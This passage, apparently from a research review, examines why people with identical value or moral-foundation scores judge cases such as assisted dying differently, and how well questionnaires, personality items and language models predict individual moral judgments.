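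People within each country also differed a great deal. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in Britain came from at least half of the people asked. In India none did, although the Indian students were mostly writing in a second language and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their answers. Two students from the same country who care equally about equality may therefore have quite different situations in mind. Lists like these are incomplete, since people tend to leave out what they take for granted. The British participants did not mention women or black people under equality, though earlier British research had identified both as common examples.

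In a second study, Hanel and colleagues gave 427 Brazilian and 250 British students examples of this kind and asked which of six values each one promoted. They counted a match as correct if students chose the intended value significantly more often than any other answer. The British matched 110 of 137 examples correctly and the Brazilians 94 of 138, and both groups succeeded on 86. British students recognised saving water as a way to protect the environment, although few had thought of it unprompted. People can evidently overlook a value that they would recognise if somebody named it. David might readily agree that self-direction is at stake if a friend asked him whose life it was.

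### Deciding which side the value favours

Now suppose David considers both values but thinks that caring for a dying man means easing his pain and keeping him company until the end. Caring then counts against the prescription, with a relevance of +1, so his sum becomes 1.4 − 1.0 = +0.4 and he disapproves. Reversing the direction of a value moves the sum twice as far as overlooking it does. In this case, the more David cares about others, the further the formula's prediction is from his verdict.

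Hanel and colleagues describe a real case from earlier work, in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but were less supportive of equality between men and women. In most European countries, people who value equality more also tend to favour gender equality more, but in Turkey the association was slightly negative. A system that estimated the relevance of equality in Germany and applied it in Turkey would get the direction of the association wrong. The survey data are not enough to tell why Turkey differed. Some Turkish respondents may have thought of equality between rich and poor and not considered women at all, which would be a failure of the previous step.

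The matching study also found a few sharp disagreements about what an act expresses. For "Living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of British participants chose freedom, while 84% of Brazilian participants chose self-discipline. In Schwartz's theory, freedom belongs to self-direction and self-discipline to conformity, which are on opposing sides of the circle. Only five examples divided the two countries this strongly, so such reversals seem uncommon. However, the study compared majorities and was not designed to show how often people in the same country interpret an act differently.

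### Whether typical examples strengthen the link

Value scores might predict behaviour better when the act is a typical example of the value. Tradition scores might, for example, predict church attendance better among Christians than among Hindus. Some indirect evidence supports this. In experiments by Maio and colleagues in 2009, people were more likely to act on a value after thinking about a typical example of it than after thinking about an untypical one. Bardi and Schwartz developed a list of value-related behaviours in Israel, and these behaviours correlated less strongly with values when other researchers used the list in Canada. Hanel (2016) suggests in *Human values and value instantiations* that the behaviours may have been less typical of the values in Canada, but the two samples could have differed in other ways.

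Hanel directly tested a related idea, that typical examples matter more to people. He asked 154 Brazilian and 96 British students to rate how strongly they would feel each of seven emotions if someone close to them did or failed to do each of 12 things, such as saving water or keeping a secret. If the idea is right, the ratings for doing an act and failing to do it should differ more in the country where the act is a typical example. The countries differed significantly in 35 of 70 relevant comparisons, but only 21 of those 35 differences were in the predicted direction, a split that chance alone would often produce. The largest effects fitted the prediction somewhat better, with six of eight in the right direction.

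More importantly for prediction, the same data show that students' ratings of how important each value was to them barely correlated with their feelings about the concrete acts. There were exceptions, such as British students who valued wealth and said they would be happier if someone close to them bought luxurious things (a correlation of 0.40). But the correlations followed no consistent pattern and were not significant after correction for the number of tests. The samples were small enough that the study could have missed moderate correlations, and feelings about a friend's act are not quite moral judgments. Hanel and colleagues were right to describe the effect of typicality on the link between values and behaviour as an unanswered question.

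### Believing different facts

Clara and David may also agree about what each value requires but disagree about why the man wants to die. Suppose both think that caring and self-direction favour the prescription if the wish to die is his own, and count against it if he has given in to the feeling that he is a burden. Each value then has a relevance of −1 in the first situation and +1 in the second. If *p* is the probability that he has given in to that feeling, the expected sum is 2.4 × (2*p* − 1). Clara puts *p* at 0.1 and gets −1.9. David, who has watched a relative apologise for the cost of her care, puts it at 0.6 and gets +0.5. They share every value, and their verdicts differ only because their estimates of *p* differ.

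The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues called such beliefs informational assumptions. People who believe in witchcraft, for example, may condemn a curse as an assault. Kurt Gray and his colleagues explain moral disagreement in general by differences in beliefs about harm. According to *The theory of dyadic morality*, by Schein and Gray (2018), an act seems more immoral the more it seems to involve an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. On this account, people share a concern with harm but disagree about who is being harmed.

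In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking Americans how vulnerable various targets were to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. In one study, 400 people also judged six contentious acts, such as detaining illegal immigrants for long periods and burning the American flag. Political ideology alone explained 31% of the variance in judgments of the acts that mainly offend liberals and 21% for those that mainly offend conservatives. Adding the vulnerability ratings raised these figures by 11 and 10 percentage points.

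A later study of 932 people is more relevant to the problem of Clara and David because it tested whether beliefs add predictive power beyond a person's moral scores. The first step of the regression included ideology and two scores from a short Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one for care and fairness and one for the binding foundations. The table shows what the vulnerability ratings added.

| Whose vulnerability people rated | One of the two acts they judged | Variance added |
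|---|---|---|
| The environment | Dumping recyclable plastic in a forest | 10 points |
| Immigrants, Muslims and transgender people | Reporting a family of illegal immigrants to the police | 5 points |
| God, Jesus and the Bible | Burning a Bible for fun | 4 points |
| Authorities, state troopers and corporate leaders | Showing no respect to a police officer | 2 points |

People with the same scores and politics therefore judge differently depending on whom they consider vulnerable, though the effect is modest for three of the four themes. The true effect may be smaller still, because Womick and colleagues combined the foundations into two averages. A separate purity score might have accounted for some of what the vulnerability ratings added to predictions of how people judge Bible burning.

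Gray's group and the defenders of moral foundations theory disagree about what these results mean. Womick and colleagues call the foundations account circular because its questionnaire asks for moral judgments about sex and religion, which researchers then use to explain moral judgments about sex and religion. A belief that someone is easily hurt, by contrast, is not in itself a moral judgment. Goya-Tocchetto, a co-author, concludes in Buffalo Insights, a publication of the University at Buffalo's management school, that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". Womick told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the extreme left and the extreme right rank the four themes in the same order of vulnerability but differ in how large they think the gaps are.

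The objection about overlap is fair and applies to several results in the previous section, but the vulnerability ratings have some of the same problem. Two of the three questions use the words "mistreatment" and "victimization", which are partly moral, and a person who already thinks it wrong to burn a flag may say for that reason that flags are vulnerable to mistreatment. In Schein and Gray's own theory, people condemn what they see as harmful and also come to see harm in what they condemn. Ideology also continued to predict judgments after controlling for the vulnerability ratings, so different beliefs about victims do not explain the whole political difference.

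Beliefs about a case also depend partly on values. Niemi and Young (2016) report in *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible* that people who endorse the binding foundations more strongly are more likely to see victims as contaminated and to hold them responsible for what happened. Value scores therefore partly predict what a person will believe, so beliefs can explain why people with equal scores judge a case differently only to the extent that beliefs vary independently of values.

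Asking Clara and David to rate a dying man's vulnerability would not help much, because both would call him especially vulnerable. Clara thinks he is vulnerable to pain and David thinks he is vulnerable to pressure, so it would be more useful to ask what harm each of them fears.

### Weighing the values against each other

Clara and David may weigh the values differently even if they agree on the facts and on which side each value favours. Suppose the man's wish is clearly his own, but his wife begs him to wait, and both think caring about her counts against the prescription. The sum is +0.4 for both, which is so close to zero that a small difference in weights would make it negative.

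People with identical scores on a values questionnaire are still likely to differ in their values, because questionnaires measure values imprecisely. Given the average reliability of the nineteen value scores, the true scores of two people with the same result typically differ by about half a standard deviation. Clara may be more committed to self-direction than David, and three questionnaire items could easily miss the difference.

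A person's general priorities may also fail to settle a particular conflict. Hanel and colleagues cite the hypothesis that values are truisms, which people endorse without much thought or argument. Someone who has never had to choose between a man's wishes and his wife's distress may not have decided how much each matters, and will work it out when the case arises. Clara might think of her own marriage when she does this, and David might think of his mother's last months.

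Some people do not add up considerations. If David believes that a doctor must never help to end a life, no consideration of self-direction, however strong, will change his verdict. The formula can imitate such a rule only by giving one value enormous relevance for David but not for Clara. A questionnaire on the importance of general goals contains no item about which acts a person rules out absolutely.

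### Who is involved

Suppose next that the man's son, rather than a doctor, hands him the drug. Clara may consider this a last act of devotion, while David may think a son's duty is to stay out of it. People apply different standards to the same act in different relationships. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a cross-cultural study, gives the example of cruel remarks about a person's weight, which people tolerate from parents but not from colleagues.

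In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) measured these standards by asking 423 Americans what people in each of 20 relationships owe one another. Participants rated four functions from −100 to 100: care, reciprocity, hierarchy (respecting differences in authority) and mating. Ratings for care averaged 92 for romantic partners, 25 for housemates, and 8 for a boss and employee. Ratings for hierarchy averaged 85 for a boss and employee and −4 for housemates. A second group of 1,320 people then judged how wrong 12 everyday acts were, such as walking away from someone who is crying. Each person judged all 12 acts within a single relationship.

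The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments well. In a model that also included how common each act was and how specifically it violated one function, they accounted for 63% of the variance in mean wrongness judgments. Expectations alone accounted for 30% and commonness alone for 8%. Expectations also did better than genetic relatedness, closeness or interdependence. Relationships with similar expectations about care, mating or hierarchy tended to produce similar judgments of the corresponding acts, but this did not hold for reciprocity. (A later *Author Correction* revised some of the statistics without changing the conclusions.)

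These percentages are much higher than those for value scores, but they measure something different. The expectations are averages from one group of people applied to another, so they help predict how wrong people in general will consider an act between siblings or colleagues, but not how Clara's judgment will differ from David's. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine in depth how differences between observers affect judgments.

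Their first study shows that people's expectations vary. Across the 20 relationships, the standard deviation averaged 38 points for care and 54 for hierarchy. When people rated how much a boss should care for an employee, the average was only 8 and the standard deviation was 50, so many people expect a good deal of care and many others expect none. Some of this spread is noise, and some reflects how people use the scale. Expectations also differ between cultures. Earlier research found that people in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider range of others, including strangers, than people in New Haven did. In another study, American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, and Egyptian wives thought the opposite. Two women with the same benevolence score could therefore disagree about who should sit with a dying man.

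Relationships can also change how much motives count. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to an actor's state of mind varies between kin, strangers and members of other groups, and between cultures. Clara and David may agree that the son acted out of love but disagree about whether that excuses him.

### The dilemmas people actually have

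In many experiments, most moral questions concern strangers, but most everyday moral questions involve people who know each other, so relationships are more than a minor complication. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) examined 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers developed a list of 29 types of dilemma, had people label 5,090 posts, and trained a model to label the rest. A post could belong to several types.

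About 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boyfriend. In 44%, the writer was doing something that someone in a relationship with them disapproved of, and in 24% the writer was failing to do something that the other person expected. Commenters condemned such failures about 24% of the time, compared with 31% for posts overall and 45% for cheating. A user whose father has obtained the lethal drug might similarly ask a chatbot whether she is wrong to refuse to be in the room when he takes it. Clara and David could agree about assisted dying and still give her different answers.

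Yudkin and colleagues also counted words associated with each moral foundation and compared the counts with the types of dilemma. Disputes over sharing things out correlated at 0.29 with fairness language, but lying, revealing a secret, invading someone's privacy and failing to do what a relative expects all correlated below 0.1 with the language of every foundation. Counting words is crude, since a post about a betrayed confidence may contain no word for loyalty. The researchers also did not measure anybody's values, so the results don't show that foundation scores would fail on these dilemmas. But they give reason to doubt that the scores would be as accurate here as on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, whose acts Clifford and colleagues chose because each clearly violates one foundation.

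Reddit posters are younger than average, and the forum attracts doubtful cases rather than atrocities. The researchers checked how much the pattern depended on the site by asking a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types in this sample correlated at 0.73 with those on Reddit. Accidental harm was the most common type, but three of the top four were relationship dilemmas.

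### Describing the case better or knowing the person better

A developer can deal with some of these failures by collecting better information about the case, while others require more information about the user. The formula can be extended to show the difference. Write the relevance of a value for one person as its average relevance for everybody plus a personal deviation. The prediction then has two parts:

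prediction = sum of (weight × average relevance) + sum of (weight × personal deviation)

Measuring the case better improves only the first part. It can fix errors such as ignoring self-direction or mistaking a son for a doctor, which makes the scores more useful for comparing people whose values differ. But the first part is the same for Clara and David, however accurately the developer measures it. To tell them apart, the developer needs the second part or knowledge of something the formula omits, such as an absolute rule.

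| Step | What to find out about the case | What to find out about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that a value applies | Which values most people recognise in it | Which situations each value brings to mind |
| Choosing a side | Which side most people think each value favours | What the person counts as caring |
| Believing facts | Whether treatment has failed and whether relatives have pressed the man | What the person assumes when nobody has said |
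| Weighing values | How closely the considerations are balanced | More precise scores and any absolute rules |
| Who is involved | Whether a doctor or a son provides the drug | What the person expects of doctors and sons |

More information can also reduce disagreement. If Clara and David learn that a psychiatrist has interviewed the man alone and found no sign of depression or pressure, David may lower his estimate of *p* and approve. Researchers could test this by asking people for a verdict, supplying the missing facts and asking again. The drop in disagreement would show how much of it came from the way people filled gaps in the description. The rest must come from something else about them, or from noise.

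Supplying information can change a user's mind, which is a problem when the aim is to predict what the user would think unaided. If a system reminds David of the man's right to choose, he may change his mind and give an answer closer to the one his scores predict. The system could instead ask him about his beliefs, and the results of Womick and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen questions could add several points of explained variance. But such questions are narrow. Knowing that David fears sick people feel like a burden should help a system predict his views on assisted dying and perhaps on living wills, but it is unlikely to help with a question about a friend's broken promise.

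## Stable individual opinions that broad dimensions miss

If David gives the same verdict on assisted dying next month, his opinion is settled, even though his value scores did not predict it. When value scores explain 5% of the differences between people on a case, the other 95% could be mostly settled opinions or mostly noise. A developer needs to know which, because better information about David can help predict his settled opinions but not noise. The clearest evidence comes from political opinions, where about half of the differences between people that one broad dimension leaves unexplained are stable.

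### Separating opinions from noise

Lauderdale and colleagues could tell opinions from noise because they reanalysed a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice. Broockman, a political scientist, asked 1,137 Americans about 13 issues, such as taxes, abortion and gun control, in January 2014, and 513 of them answered again in late February. Respondents chose from a list of specific policies running from left to right, with the status quo in the middle and the typical Democratic and Republican positions on either side. Offering specific policies makes it less likely that two people with the same opinion will give different answers just because they use the scale differently.

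The model divides each answer into three parts:

answer = (link between issue and ideology × person's ideology) + idiosyncratic opinion + instability

A person's ideology is a single number that applies to every issue in both January and February. An idiosyncratic opinion also stays the same in both months, but it concerns only one issue. Instability covers everything that changed between the two months, including careless answers and real changes of mind.

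On average, this gives the split mentioned earlier of about 1/7 ideology, 3/7 idiosyncratic opinion and 3/7 instability. Two correlations illustrate where such figures come from. On an issue with these shares, people's two answers to the same question have both ideology and idiosyncratic opinion in common, so they correlate at 4/7, or 0.57. Answers to two different questions have only ideology in common, so they correlate at 1/7, or 0.14. The difference between the two correlations is the idiosyncratic share, and the gap between 0.57 and 1 is instability. With only the January answers, Lauderdale and colleagues got nearly the same estimate for ideology but could not separate idiosyncratic opinion from instability.

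These shares describe differences between people on one issue at a time, so a policy's popularity does not inflate them. A correlation of 0.57 means that people's January answers explain about a third of the variance in their February answers to the same question, whereas even a perfect measure of their ideology would explain only a seventh. However, ideology helps a little in predicting answers on every issue, while a January answer helps only with the issue it was about.

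The table gives the shares for different models and groups. In the last three rows, the idiosyncratic share is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Respondents and model | Ideology | Idiosyncratic opinion | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one ideological dimension | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone, two ideological dimensions | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| High political knowledge, one dimension | 23% | 39% | 38% |
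| Low political knowledge, one dimension | 12% | 37% | 51% |

Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share by ten points and left instability unchanged, so those ten points came from opinions that the one-dimensional model had counted as idiosyncratic. "Idiosyncratic" means only that a person's other answers do not predict the opinion, given the number of dimensions in the model. A typology with nineteen values might explain more of these opinions. If a person's score for universalism–nature predicted their opinion on environmental policy but nothing else in the survey, the model would count that opinion as idiosyncratic. The 3/7 therefore does not directly measure what value scores miss. But Schwartz's values typically explain only 2% to 5% of the variance in single acts, so they seem unlikely to explain most of that 3/7.

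The method can detect strong ideological structure where it exists. Broockman also surveyed state legislators, whose opinions on different issues were far more closely related than those of citizens. On the questions both groups answered, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens.

### Which opinions are stable

The most ideological issues were Medicare, taxes, social security and health care, which all concern the size of government. The most stable opinions were about immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care, so only health care was on both lists. People's opinions on immigration and marijuana were fairly firm but almost impossible to predict from their other opinions. A chatbot that inferred a user's view of immigration from her views on taxes would often be wrong, and would probably make the same mistake a month later. Opinions about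 unions were neither ideological nor stable, and many respondents may not have had an opinion about them.

People who knew more about politics gave more stable and more ideological answers, but the idiosyncratic share was about the same as for people who knew less. Learning about politics evidently does not make people replace their own combination of opinions with a standard one. The ideological dimension also differed between the two groups. Opinions on guns and unions predicted other opinions best for less knowledgeable people but were some of the worst predictors for more knowledgeable people. Weights that a developer estimates from one group may therefore work badly for the other.

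People were more consistent about which direction they wanted policy to move than about how far. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the options to three (left of the status quo, the status quo, and right of it), ideology's share rose from 14% to 20%, and instability's share fell by the same amount. A system may be better at predicting which side a user will take than how strongly they will take it.

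All 13 issues were prominent, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect more instability on obscure issues. The people who answered twice knew slightly more about politics than those who dropped out, so the survey probably understates instability in the general population. A developer should expect noisier answers to questions that a user has never thought about.

### Whether stable answers are real opinions

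Some political scientists doubt that most survey answers express opinions. Swatton (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Survey Response*, argues that most respondents usually make up an answer on the spot from whatever is on their mind, and that this is why answers contradict each other and change with the wording. The large share of instability fits this view. But people don't start from nothing each time, because their two answers would then be unrelated, and they correlate at 0.57.

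The two views are easier to reconcile if a person tends to think of the same things each time an issue comes up, because an opinion made up on the spot can then still be predictable. David may have no ready opinion on assisted dying, but whenever someone raises it he thinks of his relative apologising for the cost of her care, and so he disapproves.

A stable answer may also reflect a stable reaction to the question's wording, which is a more serious problem for prediction. Suppose a respondent takes "affirmative action" to mean strict quotas in both January and February. Her opposition is counted as an idiosyncratic opinion, but she might support the same policy if a chatbot described it differently. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) points out that studies of unstable opinions usually examine only one source of measurement error, although both the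 occasion and the particular item can cause it. Researchers could separate the two sources by asking about each issue in two wordings on each occasion. Without such data, the 3/7 may overstate how much idiosyncratic opinion would carry over to a new wording. It could also be too low, because two rounds of answers cannot distinguish a real change of mind from noise.

If idiosyncratic opinions are real and not just noise in survey answers, they should also affect what people do. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan examine this in an open-access book, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), using a large panel survey in Britain from 2018–19. They find that many people hold meaningful opinions in combinations that no ideology would predict, and that these opinions significantly shape their political choices.

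The book accepts that some voters choose a party first and then adopt its positions, and that ideology also explains an important part of public opinion. But people who copy a party on every issue end up with its usual combination of opinions, so copying is a poor explanation for the unusual combinations.

### Single items against broad scales

Personality researchers have found similar unexplained structure in their own questionnaires. They usually describe people by the Big Five, broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Each trait divides into narrower facets, and each facet score averages several items. One trust facet, for example, includes items about finding fault with others, having a forgiving nature and being suspicious of people's intentions. Someone can be suspicious and still forgive easily, but the facet score doesn't show this. Researchers use the term "nuance"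 for a narrow characteristic of this kind, measured by a single item and lost in broader scales.

To find out whether nuances matter, researchers predict the same outcomes from domains, facets and items. Sixty items can fit far more chance patterns than five domains, so the studies guard against overfitting in two ways. The first is penalized regression. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible, whereas the version used here, called the elastic net, minimises a larger sum:

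squared errors + *a* × (sum of the absolute weights) + *b* × (sum of the squared weights)

The penalties grow with the size of the weights, so an item gets a large weight only if it improves the fit enough to offset them. The first penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The second spreads weight across strongly correlated items, where ordinary regression might give one a large positive weight and another a large negative one. The researchers choose the strength of the penalties by repeatedly fitting the model on most of the training group and checking its errors on the rest.

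The second safeguard is to test the models on separate people. Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, fitted their models on a random two thirds of their participants, predicted the outcomes of the other third, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Averaging items is one way of weighting them, so the item model can always reproduce the domain model. If only the domains mattered, the item model's extra flexibility would only fit noise, and it would predict slightly worse for new people.

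Stewart and colleagues found that items were the best predictors for 51 of 53 outcomes among 6,126 American adults, who had completed a 60-item questionnaire and reported on matters such as their well-being, health and driving. Mõttus, Bates and colleagues, in *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality*, found a larger advantage for items among 3,561 Estonians, using a 240-item questionnaire and ten outcomes, including education, body mass index, smoking and alcohol consumption. Most participants also had a partner, relative or friend fill in the questionnaire about them.

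| Study | Figure reported | Domains | Facets | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | Mean of 53 outcomes | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Mõttus and colleagues, self-reports only | Median of 10 outcomes | 4.1% | 5.6% | 8.05% |
| Mõttus and colleagues, self-reports combined with another person's ratings | Median of 10 outcomes | 4.2% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The second person's ratings helped the item model most, probably because single items are noisy and a second opinion cancels some of the noise. But items are less noisy than is often assumed. Mõttus and colleagues estimate that a typical personality item has a retest correlation of about 0.65 over one to two weeks, close to that of a single sacrificial dilemma.

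Many of the American outcomes were self-report psychological scales, and some closely resembled the trait items, which probably explains why all the American percentages are higher. *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions* (Seeboth and Mõttus, 2018) is less open to this objection. It used a British study of 8,719 people that measured most of the 40 outcomes five years after the traits, and 50 items still explained about 30% more variance than the Big Five. In Estonia, no item mentioned smoking or alcohol, yet items predicted smoking history and the amount people drank more than twice as well as facets did. Two items about overeating helped predict body mass index, but without them the remaining items still explained 8% of the variance, about as much as the facets explained with those two items included.

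The direct comparison on new people is better evidence for nuances than the analysis of item residuals. Stewart and colleagues removed from each item everything that the facets could predict, and the residuals still explained 20.0% of the variance. They conclude that the predictive information is often in the unique part of the items. But each residual is an item minus a weighted sum of other items, so a regression can combine the residuals to rebuild the original items. For example, if the residuals of two items, *x* and *y*, are *x* − 0.5*y* and *y* − 0.5*x*, adding half of the second to the first gives 0.75*x*, which is the first item in different units. The regression's penalties make rebuilding harder but do not prevent it.

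Items also gave predictions more specific to each outcome than domains did. Stewart and colleagues tested how well a model trained on one outcome predicted the others, relative to models trained on those outcomes. This relative performance averaged 0.45 for domains and 0.31 for items in one half of the survey, and 0.34 and 0.24 in the other. Models using the five domain scores tend to rank people similarly whatever the outcome, with agreeable and conscientious people predicted to do well on everything. The items' greater specificity could matter more than their gain in accuracy for predicting person-by-case variation in moral judgments.

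Narrow items can help predict both narrow and broad outcomes. In the American study, eleven raters judged how broad each outcome was, from risky driving (narrow) to life satisfaction (broad), and breadth made almost no difference to how well any of the models did. In Estonia, the broadest outcome was education, and 143 of the 240 items contributed to predicting it. Items explained 27% of its variance, 59% more than facets did. Mõttus and colleagues compare this to genetics, where thousands of gene variants with tiny effects add up to a useful prediction. But facets predicted how often people ate sweets slightly better than items did, though neither predicted it well.

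### From trait items to value items

All three studies are about personality traits rather than value questionnaires, and none used judgments of moral cases as outcomes. The method would transfer easily, since anyone with answers to Schwartz's 57 items could compare predictions from the four value groups, the nineteen values and the individual items, using people whose data were not used to fit the weights.

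The nineteen values resemble facets more than domains, so the relevant comparison is between facets and items. With self-reports, items explained 16% more than facets in the American study and 44% more in the Estonian one. If value items improved on value scores by as much, they would explain 6% or 7% of the differences between people on a case where the scores explain 5%. This gain would be worthwhile because it requires no further questions, but most of the stable differences would remain unexplained.

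The gain could be smaller for Schwartz's questionnaire, because the three items for each value are deliberately similar. It could be larger for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, where one scale mixes statements about chastity with general ones about disgust. But some of those items are close to opinions on specific cases, so a fair test would leave out any that overlap with the case being predicted, as Mõttus and colleagues did with overeating. An item about strangers or borders might help to predict an idiosyncratic opinion on immigration, though a direct question about immigration would do better.

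### A separate model for each person

A developer can also start from a person's judgments and infer the dimensions behind them. *Research Report* describes how Over and Greenberg did this with fifteen moral dimensions for Clearer Thinking, a website with free tools for self-reflection. They wrote 323 scenarios. In one, a character called Poe cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. They also listed 38 principles that might make an act wrong, including dishonesty, illegality and disrespect for authority. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, rated how strongly each principle applied to each scenario, and a person decided where the models clearly disagreed.

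Next, 359 Americans each rated about 130 of the scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral). Over and Greenberg fitted a separate regression to each participant's ratings, with the language models' scores as predictors. A participant who gives high ratings to scenarios that involve dishonesty will have a high weight for dishonesty. Over and Greenberg allowed no negative weights, on the assumption that nobody thinks an act is better because it is dishonest. They then reduced the 38 principles to 15 by dropping those that were vague, added little accuracy or appeared in few people's models.

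Each model was tested on ratings held back from the same person. The median R² was 0.47 and the mean was 0.38. The mean is lower because the models predicted some people very badly. Those people may judge by other principles, or they may have answered inconsistently.

The R² of 0.47 concerns differences between the scenarios that one person rated, whereas the percentages for values, ideology and nuances concern differences between people. The R² is far higher than anything value scores achieve, but that doesn't mean it reflects better prediction of how people differ. Everybody sees many of the differences between the scenarios, which range from a grandparent praising a child's smile to a man drugging an acquaintance in order to rape her. A model can predict that a participant will judge the second act more harshly without knowing anything about that participant.

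In the hypothetical study from earlier sections, the case effect made up 45 of the 100 points of variance and the person effect 10. The person effect is constant within one person's ratings, which leaves 90 points, so predicting those ratings from each act's average severity rating alone would give an R² of 45/90, or 0.50. The real shares in the Clearer Thinking data may differ, but a median of 0.47 is compatible with models that have learned mostly what everyone agrees on. A more informative test would predict each person's held-back ratings from other people's average ratings of the same scenarios, then measure how much the personal weights add.

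The weights do seem to reflect something personal. The weight for the Christianity dimension correlated at 0.28 with being a Christian, which participants reported separately. The dog scenario divided people sharply, with 26% giving it the highest possible rating and 8% the lowest. The 45 raters with positive weights for both impurity and social taboos gave it an average of 4.2, compared with 1.5 among the 15 with zero weights for both. The fitting method may account for part of that gap, because a harsh rating of the dog scenario raises the rater's weights for impurity and taboos if it is among the ratings used to fit them. But one rating in a hundred or so cannot have a large effect, and the gap is more than half the length of the scale.

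### Whether people use different principles

Over and Greenberg also report that eight or fewer dimensions were enough for more than half of the participants, and ten or fewer for about 90%. These dimensions differed from person to person, which Over and Greenberg take as a sign that people often rely on fundamentally different principles. If so, a typology that uses the same dimensions for everyone would score many people on dimensions that are irrelevant to them.

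But chance could produce much of this pattern. A dimension that doesn't matter to a person will still correlate slightly with that person's ratings, and its estimated weight is as likely to be positive as negative. The method keeps it if the weight is positive. If the fifteen dimensions were unrelated to each other and a person cared about only one, the method would keep an average of eight, that one and seven others. Which others it kept would vary randomly from person to person.

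The dimensions are related, which should reduce the number selected by chance but makes it harder to tell which ones matter. Acts that harm vulnerable people usually cause emotional pain too. If the scores for two dimensions correlate at 0.9 across the scenarios, each weight is about 2.3 times as uncertain as if they were unrelated. Of two people with identical values, one could easily get a positive weight for harm to the vulnerable and the other for emotional pain. Over and Greenberg recognise that a zero weight does not prove indifference, since related dimensions may already account for the concern. They dropped physical pain from the list because it improved the predictions for very few people, but it is hard to believe that so few people object to causing pain.

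Some weights are clearly more than chance, such as the weight on dishonesty, which was positive for 86% of participants when chance would produce half. To test the claim that people use different principles, one could randomly split each person's ratings in half, fit a model to each half and check whether both models keep the same dimensions. If they do, people really do differ in which principles they use.

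### Scores from language models and the choice of dimensions

The language models' scores are the same for every participant, so they cannot capture disagreements like those between Clara and David. If one participant thinks that eating a dead dog betrays it and another thinks only of hygiene, the model can represent the difference only by giving them different weights for loyalty and impurity in all scenarios. The two language models may also make the same mistakes, which the human check would have missed because it covered only scenarios on which they differed.

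A subtler risk is that a language model may give an act high scores on many principles simply because the act is terrible. Over and Greenberg tried to prevent this through their scoring instructions. Those for abuse of power, for instance, include the example of a man who poisons his neighbour's pet out of spite, which should score 0 because he has no power over the neighbour. If the scores still partly reflected how bad an act is overall, that would raise the R² without revealing anything about the individual.

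Over and Greenberg chose the fifteen dimensions partly for how accurately they predicted participants' ratings, then reported accuracy on the same participants. Holding back ratings protects the weights from overfitting but does not fully protect the choice of dimensions. The effect is probably small, because the choice rested on some 47,000 ratings and the full list of 38 principles was slightly more accurate. The same team also wrote both the scenarios and the principles, which may matter more. Everyday dilemmas like those on Reddit would be a harder test, since nobody wrote them with a list of principles in mind.

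The study also doesn't show how much of the unexplained variation is noise. For 77% of the scenarios, at least one person chose 0 and at least one chose 5, but some of these extreme answers were probably slips. In a scenario where Poe lies to a friend about when he can repay a loan, one of 130 people gave a 0 and the next lowest rating was 1.2, so Over and Greenberg suspect an accident. If participants rated some scenarios again a few weeks later, researchers could divide the unexplained part into noise and stable opinion, as Lauderdale and colleagues did for politics. A person who twice rates the dog scenario far more harshly than the fifteen weights predict probably has an opinion about dogs that the dimensions miss.

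## Predicting a person's ratings with a language model

A language model can predict how a person will judge a new case from a description in words, a list of past answers or an interview transcript, whereas the weighted-sum formula needs a number for every dimension. The model can therefore use any written opinion, such as the person's view of dogs. Past answers to similar questions help most, and seem to account for roughly 15% to 27% of the differences between people on a single case. Demographic facts add very little outside politics, and even detailed information about a person helps much less when the new questions are on a different topic.

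To test such predictions, researchers give a model some information about a person, have it predict answers it has not seen, and compare its accuracy with that of a model given only the case. A model without personal information can at best learn how people in general answer each case, which is the case effect. Any improvement on that must come from the person effect or the person-by-case effect. The test does not separate these two, so a model that has learned only that Ben is a harsh judge will also show an improvement.

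### How much a persona can explain

Early experiments mostly used personas. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first checked how much persona information could help. They analysed ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, for example for toxicity, politeness or irony. The datasets also recorded the raters' demographics, such as age and gender, and sometimes their attitudes. In a regression, these persona variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70%.

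Those percentages are shares of the total variance, including the case effect. As a share of the differences between people on the same text, the 10.6% becomes about 14%, which is still small.

Hu and Collier then added the persona variables to the prompts of six models, including GPT-4, for four of the datasets. Averaged over the models, at least one measure of accuracy improved in each dataset, but the gains were small and some models did worse. GPT-4's predictions explained 56% of the variance in one set of toxicity ratings without the persona and 53% with it. On the same ratings, Llama-2-70b improved from 17% to 40%. The persona variables themselves explained only 3% of the variance, so most of that gain is very unlikely to have come from information about the raters. The longer prompt may have helped a weak model answer in the right format.

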